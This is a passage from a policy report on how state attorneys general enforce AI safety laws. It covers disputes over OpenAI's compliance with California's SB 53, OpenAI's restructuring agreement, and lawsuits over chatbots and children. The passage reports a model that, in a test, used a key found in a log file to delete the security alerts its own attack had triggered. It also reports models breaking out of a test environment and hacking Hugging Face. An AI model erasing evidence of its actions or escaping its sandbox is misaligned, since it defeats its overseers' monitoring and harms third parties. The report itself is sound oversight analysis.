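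The harm is also less tangible, because a skipped safety test usually has no specific victim, whereas Facebook scanned the photos of particular Texans and the state could count the scans.

The newer laws make complaints easier to bring, because advocacy groups can check the published frameworks without waiting for a victim to notice anything, and SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. But the Texas history is a reason not to expect too much from this. Tag Suggestions and the Illinois lawsuit were both public, yet Texas did not sue until seven years after the private plaintiffs had.

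Staffing may be the most important gap. The agencies that receive safety reports will not decide whether to sue for these penalties, and neither law requires an attorney general to assign anyone to that work.

### Whether a law can work without any cases

A law can change behaviour without a lawsuit if companies obey it to avoid one. The best evidence for this comes from the Texas case itself. According to the state's petition, Facebook left Texas out when it began introducing Tag Suggestions in December 2010 because it knew the state had extra laws on biometric data. At that point, nobody had enforced the law in nine years.

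The effect lasted about six months. Texas alleged in its lawsuit that by June 2011 Facebook had decided the benefits of facial recognition outweighed the risk of liability and had added Texans to the system. Meta called the claims meritless, and no court ruled on them, but the allegation fits the advice that lawyers were giving. Clifford Chance's *Texas AG Sues Meta (FKA Facebook) Over Biometric Data Collection and Use* (2022) told clients that the absence of private suits reduced the risk of litigation under the Texas law, even though its penalties were five times as high as the Illinois maximum.

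The same reasoning suggests that SB 53 will deter some breaches much better than others. Publishing a framework costs little, and everyone can see when a company fails to do it. Delaying a release to finish a promised test can be expensive, and outsiders may never learn that the company skipped the test. If a developer puts the chance of paying a full $1 million penalty at 5%, the expected cost is $50,000, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The company might still fear bad publicity or a suit under a broader law, but the statutory penalty would add little deterrence.

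A single case can make companies fear an old law much more. Six weeks after Texas sued Meta, the law firm Winston & Strawn (2022) urged companies to comply with other "seemingly dormant" biometric statutes. Meta also paid for conduct that began in 2011, so years without enforcement hadn't protected it. An early SB 53 case could likewise matter far more for the example it sets than for the penalty.

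Enforcement can also lead legislators to revise a law. In 2025 Texas exempted the use of biometric data to develop AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person. The same amendment, now in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, tightened the law by providing that a photo's presence on the internet is not by itself consent.

The number of cases can't show whether a law deters companies, because there may be no cases whether every company obeys the law or every company ignores it. Facebook's launch is informative only because the company treated Texas differently from other states for a few months. Frontier developers usually release the same model nationwide, so researchers usually can't make that comparison. They can partly make up for this by checking whether the promises in companies' published frameworks became more specific after January 2026,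 and whether the system cards show that the companies kept them.

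## The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, the first alleged breach of SB 53

On 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first accusation that a company had broken the law, alleging that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its own published framework called for. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and the company's denial. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. By December 2026 no inquiry, settlement or lawsuit over the model had become public.

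### What OpenAI had promised

The dispute depends on a few lines of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company last revised more than five months before Newsom signed SB 53. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model can reach a "High" level or a more dangerous "Critical" one. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

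OpenAI's table of requirements for each level listed three for a High cybersecurity model: security controls, misuse safeguards before outsiders get access, and misalignment safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

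A neighbouring column of the table describes two risks these safeguards address. Hackers could attack on a larger scale, and a model with High cybersecurity ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could get around the sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI put the condition about autonomy in the risk column but not in the list of safeguards.

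In a second table, OpenAI wrote that it would require a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model that reached High in any tracked category, again with no condition about autonomy. But OpenAI headed that column "Potential response" and the safeguards column in the first table "guidelines", so its lawyers could argue that it made no firm promise in either table.

### The alleged breach

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that the company was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI described this as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations. In one, which simulates attacks on a computer network, it solved 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

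OpenAI then described its cybersecurity safeguards, which included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, tracking suspicious accounts and requiring identity checks for some users. All of these address misuse by people. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before release.

If that is right, OpenAI broke SB 53's requirement that a large frontier developer follow its own framework. An attorney general could also look at the system card, where OpenAI wrote that the High classification meant "activating the associated safeguards". If those included the misalignment safeguards and OpenAI had not applied them, that could be a misleading statement about compliance. OpenAI would have a better defense to this second claim, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements but not the duty to follow a framework.

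The public evidence leaves two questions open. The first is how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model and under what controls, because OpenAI tied the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use, while the Midas Project objected to a public release. The second is whether OpenAI had safeguards that the system card omits, since the card only summarizes a longer internal report on safeguards. A subpoena could answer both quickly.

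### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the company's full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The company based that finding on proxy evaluations, which measure something related to long-range autonomy, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

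Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. He said OpenAI should have admitted that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, instead of claiming ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

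The framework's text supports the critics, though perhaps not by enough to make a penalty case easy. In OpenAI's favour, the misalignment safeguards seem aimed at the risk of a model escaping its controls, which OpenAI described as arising only with autonomy. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but no court has decided whether to treat a safety framework that way. Judges are also usually wary of penalising conduct that a rule did not clearly forbid.

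The evidence on autonomy is also mixed. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the test results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model found a key in a log file, used it to delete the security alerts its attack had set off, and finished the task. But it failed the hardest exercises, and it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

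OpenAI could not rule out High cybersecurity ability, so it assumed the model had it. It also could not measure autonomy definitively, but there it relied on proxies and concluded that the model fell short. An attorney general would probably press this difference hardest, because the autonomy conclusion spared the company extra work.

### Two more disputes with OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had described the danger of a model getting around a sandbox in the disputed table. The attack can't settle the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it involved other models. KQED reported that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

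The attack started a new dispute over the framework when Encode and the Midas Project said the models appeared to have met its Critical standard for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written that it would halt further development until it specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had reached that level, and OpenAI did not answer directly. The company later wrote that it had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the attack to strengthen its isolation and monitoring.

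The Midas Project's next allegation was easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it said explained how its practices matched new legal requirements, including SB 53. The framework covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In it, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each risk. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three breaches. If each release were one violation, OpenAI would face a maximum penalty of $3 million.

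OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It pointed out that it had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But that framework has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so those assessments could not fully replace the missing ones.

This claim requires much less technical judgement than the February one, since anybody can check whether a system card lists a tier. OpenAI's best defense may be that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them. To test that defense, an attorney general would have to ask for the internal assessments. If they don't exist, OpenAI departed from its framework. If they do, the state could still argue that OpenAI should have summarised them in its transparency reports.

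All the publicly documented SB 53 disputes of 2026 concern OpenAI, whose frameworks were specific enough for outsiders to check against its releases. Other developers did not necessarily comply more fully.

### Reading the office's silence

In February a representative of the attorney general told Nolan that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency and safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Offices give this answer whether or not they have opened an inquiry, so it is almost no evidence either way.

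Bonta's office does announce some inquiries, however. In January it publicised an investigation into sexual images that people had made with Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI. In September it announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in early October it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In the same release, the office said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws and was ready to enforce two forthcoming laws on children's chatbots and toys, but it did not mention SB 53.

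The office's silence is stronger evidence against an inquiry if it usually announces its inquiries. Suppose that in February there was a 30% chance of an inquiry into GPT-5.3-Codex. If the office announces half of its AI inquiries, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 18%. If it announces nine in ten, the chance falls to 4%, and if it announces only one in ten, to 28%. Outsiders see only the announced inquiries, so they can't tell which of these rates is closest to the real one.

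OpenAI's ambiguous wording is a good reason not to sue. Another is that OpenAI had classified the model as High out of caution, and penalising the company for what followed might lead companies to classify their models less cautiously. But neither reason explains why the office would avoid asking questions, since a letter requesting the misalignment report would have taken little effort.

Low public attention explains the February case better than the September one. By September, reporters were following OpenAI closely, the alleged omission was plain, and the office was already investigating the company, but it still made no public response under SB 53. The office may have folded the complaint into its larger inquiry or preferred to use other laws. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on claims of public nuisance and deceptive safety promises, according to the Associated Press' *California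 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Staffing could explain a slow start, because few government lawyers could judge a dispute over proxy tests for autonomy. But the office now has new AI staff, and in September it had enough people to take on a much larger investigation of the same company. This suggests the delay reflects priorities more than a complete lack of capacity. The law's novelty matters too, since a defeat in the first SB 53 case would weaken every later one. Ten months is also much less than California's Consumer Privacy Act took to produce a public settlement.

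The most probable account is that the office considered the February claim arguable but minor, and then found a stronger case in the Hugging Face attack. A confidential inquiry remains possible. Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Weak or ambiguous claim | A letter closing the matter, or state guidance that adopts OpenAI's reading |
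| Confidential inquiry | Court papers or disclosures to investors that mention a demand for records about GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Too few staff | Budget requests for technical experts, and similar delays in other AI matters |
| Low public attention | Quick action on an equally technical breach that made national news |
| New law without precedent | A first SB 53 case over something simple, such as a company that published no framework |

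A change in OpenAI's conduct would be weaker evidence. By September the company was writing that models with advanced hacking ability need safeguards against their own misaligned actions, during internal development as well as after release. The Midas Project had demanded something similar in February, but the Hugging Face attack explains the change at least as well as pressure from the state does.

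California generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty. If that limit applies to SB 53, a claim over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex could expire in early February 2027, unless a court decided that the year began later or that the breach was continuing. The attorney general's office could also ask OpenAI to agree to a later deadline, and they could keep that agreement private.

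## OpenAI's restructuring and the pull of home-state companies

Before SB 53 took effect, Bonta's office was negotiating with OpenAI over its plan to change its corporate structure. The negotiation is the fullest public record of how the office treats a frontier developer based in its own state. In October 2025 OpenAI accepted new safety obligations and said it would stay in California. Some critics took the deal as proof of the company's influence, but it also gave the state a closer view of OpenAI's safety decisions than SB 53 does.

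### Power over a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and was entitled to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep some shares but give up control.

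A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, but the people it serves are usually too numerous and scattered to enforce that duty, so the attorney general does it for them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California attorney general's power extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, as the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between Bonta's office and OpenAI explains.

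An attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53 after a breach, but charity law would have let Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, sue to stop the restructuring before it happened. OpenAI had little time for a court fight, because it had to complete the change by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes Bonta's investigation as lasting a year and a half.

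### Why California turned Musk down

Two of OpenAI's competitors asked Bonta to go further. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta urged him in December 2024 to stop the conversion. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, had already sued OpenAI in federal court. He and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, asked Bonta's office to make them "relators", private people whom the attorney general allows to sue in the state's name.

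On 14 April 2025, the California attorney general's office refused Musk's request to sue OpenAI. Its letter said that the request didn't serve the public interest and that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for himself. It added that a relator generally has no personal stake in the case, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had bid $97 billion for control of OpenAI. His lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy the company if its nonprofit structure stayed in place.

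The next day, OpenAI gave the federal court a copy of the California attorney general's refusal to join Musk's suit (*Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025). Musk's lawyers told the judge that the decision was only preliminary and that he might challenge it (Harrison, *Musk may challenge California on any decision not to join suit*, 2025). The attorney general's office declined in June to reconsider (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025). Musk lost the suit in May 2026, when an advisory jury found that he had sued too late and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict did not settle whether donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory can challenge its conversion at all, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

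The refusal is weak evidence that Bonta was protecting OpenAI. His office was already investigating the company, and a relator suit would have given a competitor a role in the state's case. Complaints under SB 53 could raise a similar problem, because rival laboratories are well placed to spot a broken safety promise but would also profit if OpenAI had to delay a model. An attorney general can investigate a rival's tip without letting the rival take part in the case.

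### What OpenAI gave up

Charities, foundations and labour leaders also petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions", but by then the company had announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new for-profit company. According to Delaware's announcement, pressure from both attorneys general led to this change.

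The two offices spent the following months on the details. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compared the result with what came before:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole company | None | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
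| Mission takes priority over profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes | No | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | $130 billion, or 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

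The safety terms are unusual for a charity case. On safety and security matters, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the for-profit company, but he can attend its board meetings and receive the information its directors get.

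OpenAI also agreed to have senior managers meet Bonta's office every quarter and to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. It must give 21 days' notice before certain major changes, such as a change of control, and the attorney general can hire experts to review them at the nonprofit's expense. These terms give Bonta regular access to the company, which SB 53 doesn't provide. The power to stop a model belongs to the committee, though, and to intervene, the attorney general would have to show that its members had neglected their duties.

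Bonta announced that OpenAI "will remain right here in California", but under the agreement, both parts of the company will have their headquarters there subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law and the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission. If the directors decided the mission required a move, OpenAI could probably leave after giving three weeks' notice.

### Capture or bargaining

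The agreement offers some support for the view that OpenAI captured its overseer. The test in charity law is whether a charity's assets serve its purpose, yet the agreement begins by describing OpenAI's thousands of jobs, the more than $1 billion it adds to California's economy each year and its future tax payments. Seven weeks before the parties signed, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had discussed leaving the state, which SFist (2025) called a "last-ditch" option. OpenAI denied having concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. Delaware's published list of commitments includes no promise about location.

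Critics also thought the state had settled for too little. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the company to hand its assets to an independent charity. The coalition cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit company in the 1990s. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Judith Bell, a coalition member, objected that the same people could sit on both of OpenAI's boards and complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The for-profit board also decides for itself which of its directors count as independent.

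The case that Bonta bargained well rests on comparing the outcome with OpenAI's first proposal, which would have ended nearly all state oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on that proposal, although it still considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission. A lawsuit might have won more, but the state could have lost, and a judge who only blocked the deal would not have added new safety terms. Bonta also had influence on other subjects during the review. He acknowledged that the review gave OpenAI an extra incentive to make ChatGPT safer for children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*.

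The agreement has worked unevenly. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally asked to delay two models and met no pushback. But the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to oversee the company. Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not yet named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, which it had promised to do within a year. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the problems that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

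Bargaining explains most of the terms better than regulatory capture does. OpenAI made its main concession, on nonprofit control, four months before the reports that it might leave California. Delaware, where the company has no comparable workforce, also accepted nearly the same safety terms. The comparison is imperfect because the two offices worked together, and Delaware has its own reason to please companies, since it earns much of its revenue from businesses that register there. The public record doesn't show whether California dropped any demands after September, though earlier drafts of the agreement could.

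### Taxes, jobs and threats to leave

Because an attorney general doesn't write the state budget, home-state companies have to influence the office indirectly, through voters, donors, the legislators who fund the office, and the attorney general's hopes of becoming governor.

California's finances now depend heavily on the AI boom. Companies in the state raised $366 billion in venture capital in the first part of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for half of it, according to Government Technology's *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn’t Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026). The article puts California's share of the national total at around 90%, but it also says the state raised three times as much as all the others combined, which would make its share about 75%. The lower share is probably closer, because Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026) gives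 a similar multiple from the same data provider.

Rising share prices, rather than investment itself, help pay for California's public services through income tax. Stock pay at twelve large technology companies supplied about 10% of the state's income-tax withholding in 2025, up from just over 6% three years earlier (Los Angeles Times, *California’s growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility*, 2026). In May 2026 Newsom announced that new revenue had erased a two-year deficit (The Spokesman-Review, *AI boom helps erase California’s multibillion-dollar budget deficit*). His budget relied on that money to delay health cuts (CalMatters, *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, 2026).

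The boom may not last. In November the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst forecast a $2 billion deficit in Becerra's first budget and more than $15 billion a year for the rest of his term. A stock market crash in 2027 would double the later deficits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026).

These figures give a governor, or an attorney general who wants to be one, a strong reason to protect the industry but a much weaker reason to spare one developer a small penalty. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the twelve companies in the tax estimate, and a $1 million fine wouldn't move share prices. A court order that delayed a major model, or a lawsuit that disrupted a stock-market listing, might. The companies' economic weight should therefore discourage the cases most able to change their conduct more than it discourages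 routine SB 53 cases.

Jobs are a weaker source of influence. California has lost 107,900 technology jobs, or 11%, since August 2022, according to *Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?* (Fox, 2026). A threat to leave also has limited force, because moving its headquarters wouldn't have freed OpenAI from Delaware's review, and California could still have claimed authority over charitable assets in the state. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where the company is based.

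### Campaign money in 2026

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The best-documented spending went to races for Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), favours a single national approach to AI regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

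In New York, a committee funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, in his unsuccessful run for Congress (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). In California, Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, as part of a $750,000 plan covering House primaries there and in Washington State (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). Meta announced $20 million for its California super PAC and $45 million for another group active in state races (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

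The industry's political money is divided. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more oversight of AI. An attorney general who sued OpenAI might therefore lose some donors and attract others. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

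A web search found no report of AI-industry money in the 2026 attorney general races in California or New York. The search could have missed money given to these candidates through state committees or DAGA, because most of the coverage relied on federal filings. The Bores race could also influence an attorney general without any direct payment, because it showed how much the industry would spend to defeat an opponent.

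### How states have treated their own companies

California's record gives only limited support to the idea that attorneys general go easier on local companies because of their economic weight. In September 2019 nearly every state joined an antitrust investigation of Google, but California and Alabama stayed out. The federal government sued Google in October 2020 along with eleven states, and California joined two months later. California joined a second federal case in January 2023, over advertising technology, and won $93 million from Google that September over location tracking. The following month it helped lead a multistate lawsuit against Meta over harm to young users.

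California's absence in 2019 may also be misleading. The state seemed equally passive about Facebook until that November, when Becerra, then attorney general, disclosed that his office had been investigating the company for more than a year. Bonta took the lead against Seattle-based Amazon, filing California's own antitrust suit in 2022. The contrast with the late start against Google fits the theory, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

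California sued Uber and Lyft, both based in San Francisco, in May 2020 for treating drivers as contractors instead of employees. After a judge ruled against the companies that August, they threatened to suspend their services in the state. The state continued the case, but the companies and their allies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure that largely exempted them from the law, and voters approved it in November. Companies that can get a law changed this way may not need to persuade an attorney general to leave it unenforced.

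Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI is the strongest evidence that his office isn't reluctant to act against home-state companies. He filed it two days before the Legislative Analyst's warning, against an industry that the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* called "a massive economic boon to the state". But the suit followed a widely reported attack, so it doesn't show how the office would treat a local company's breach that few people had noticed.

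Washington State fits the theory better. It didn't join the states that sued Microsoft alongside the federal government in 1998, or the 17 that joined the Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon in 2023. But it brought its own price-fixing case against Amazon, which ended in a $2.25 million settlement in 2022. Local companies can also give a state a reason to pursue an outsider. California, home to several of Microsoft's competitors, was one of nine states that rejected the federal settlement with Microsoft in 2001.

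Texas is harder to interpret. Tesla moved its headquarters there from California in 2021, and Paxton's largest technology cases, against Meta and Google, targeted companies that had stayed in California. In 2023 he opened an investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that had reported on ads beside extremist posts on Musk's social network, X. But X was still based in San Francisco, so Paxton's politics explain that investigation better than the company's location.

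A proper test of home-state favoritism would compare how often attorneys general act against local and outside companies for similar conduct. The closest well-known research covers courts. The economists Alexander Tabarrok and Eric Helland found that injury awards against out-of-state companies were larger in states that chose judges in partisan elections. Attorneys general also answer to local voters, but data on court awards don't include the cases they never bring.

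### New York's different balance

California companies raised $366 billion in venture capital in the same period that New York companies raised $27 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. A suit by New York's attorney general would put fewer local jobs and less tax revenue at risk than one by California's, and none of these companies could threaten to move its headquarters out of New York. They could still threaten to delay new products there.

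Some New York companies might welcome enforcement. Hugging Face is based in New York City, the city's banks are obvious targets for AI-assisted hacking, and the *New York Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright. Local economic interests could therefore make a case against a frontier developer more attractive to the state's attorney general.

New York also has less leverage. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI gives New York no meetings or notice, and most of the witnesses and records are in California. New York's distance from the companies doesn't protect its politicians from their money, as the spending against Bores showed.

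Once the RAISE Act takes effect, a developer missing one required document could violate both New York and California law. If New York sued a California-based developer over the omission and California did not, the developer's influence in its home state would be a plausible reason, though New York's higher penalties for repeat violations and differences in staffing could also explain it.

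## Chatbots and children, the priority attorneys general chose

California did not publicly respond to the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI's safety framework. Meanwhile, attorneys general across the country were putting far more visible effort into chatbots' harm to children. They began sending warning letters to chatbot companies in August 2025, and at least eleven states have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Officials of both parties signed the letters and filed the suits, relying mostly on consumer-protection laws much older than SB 53.

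### From letters to investigations

The campaign began after journalists revealed internal Meta documents that allowed its AI assistants to hold flirtatious and romantic conversations with eight-year-olds. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies. The National Association of Attorneys General named two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, and two Democrats, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, as leaders. Bonta and James signed. The group proposed no enforcement action, but it warned the companies that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" and admitted that government had acted too slowly on social media, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025).

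California and Delaware could apply more pressure because they were still reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. In September, Bonta and Jennings, both Democrats, met the company and wrote to its board about the same concerns, citing reports that linked chatbots to recent suicides. They relied on charity law and reminded the board that OpenAI's mission required adequate safety measures, as the law firm Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* explains. OpenAI accepted safety terms and regular meetings when the review ended the following month.

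Bonta also backed AB 1064, a California bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. It would have let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation and let parents sue. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, was an early target. Paxton, who had not signed the August letter, opened an investigation of the company and of Meta's AI Studio on 18 August 2025. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* reports that he was looking into possible breaches of privacy law and deceptive mental-health services. Families had already sued, just as private plaintiffs had sued first over Facebook's face scans. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son died,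 and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle with her and other families. That same month Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company under the state's consumer-protection law.

A second multistate letter, dated 9 December 2025, was more specific. Two Republicans, Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and JB McCuskey of West Virginia, and two Democrats, Matthew Platkin of New Jersey and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts, again led the effort. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, they asked thirteen companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* lists James and Florida's James Uthmeier, a Republican, among the signatories. The 42 officials threatened civil and criminal action.

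Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* presented the letter as a reply to President Trump's move against state AI laws. The signatories dated it two days before he signed the December 2025 order, after he had announced his plans. They may have had those plans in mind, but their complaints about chatbots and children largely repeated those from August.

California then pursued xAI over sexual images of real adults, and possibly minors, that people had made with Grok. In January 2026, alongside its investigation, Bonta's office sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The company said it had added measures to reject such requests. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the two sides were still talking in mid-February, and that Bonta maintained xAI allowed paying subscribers to generate some sexual content.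 Bonta added that stopping did not excuse what the company had already done.

A strengthened California law on sexually explicit deepfakes had taken effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53. Older laws also covered some of the conduct, so the office didn't have to base its demands on an untested statute.

### The suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier named the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants and accused them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The claims were negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and product liability. Uthmeier cited a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Officials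 say the suspect consulted ChatGPT about weapons and locations. When one victim's family sued earlier, OpenAI said the chatbot had given factual information available across the internet and had not encouraged the attack, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026).

Later that month a coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, and the company was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). New York leads the 42-state coalition, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), republished from the newsletter Platformer. James's office is therefore already examining OpenAI's approach to product safety and privacy, months before it can enforce the RAISE Act.

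On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list the courts and note that the states share the same lawyers and use large identical passages in their complaints. Six of the eight had signed the August 2025 letter. Far fewer had signed a different letter that November, which asked Congress not to block state AI laws:

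| State | Attorney general | Court | August 2025 letter on children | November 2025 letter defending state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
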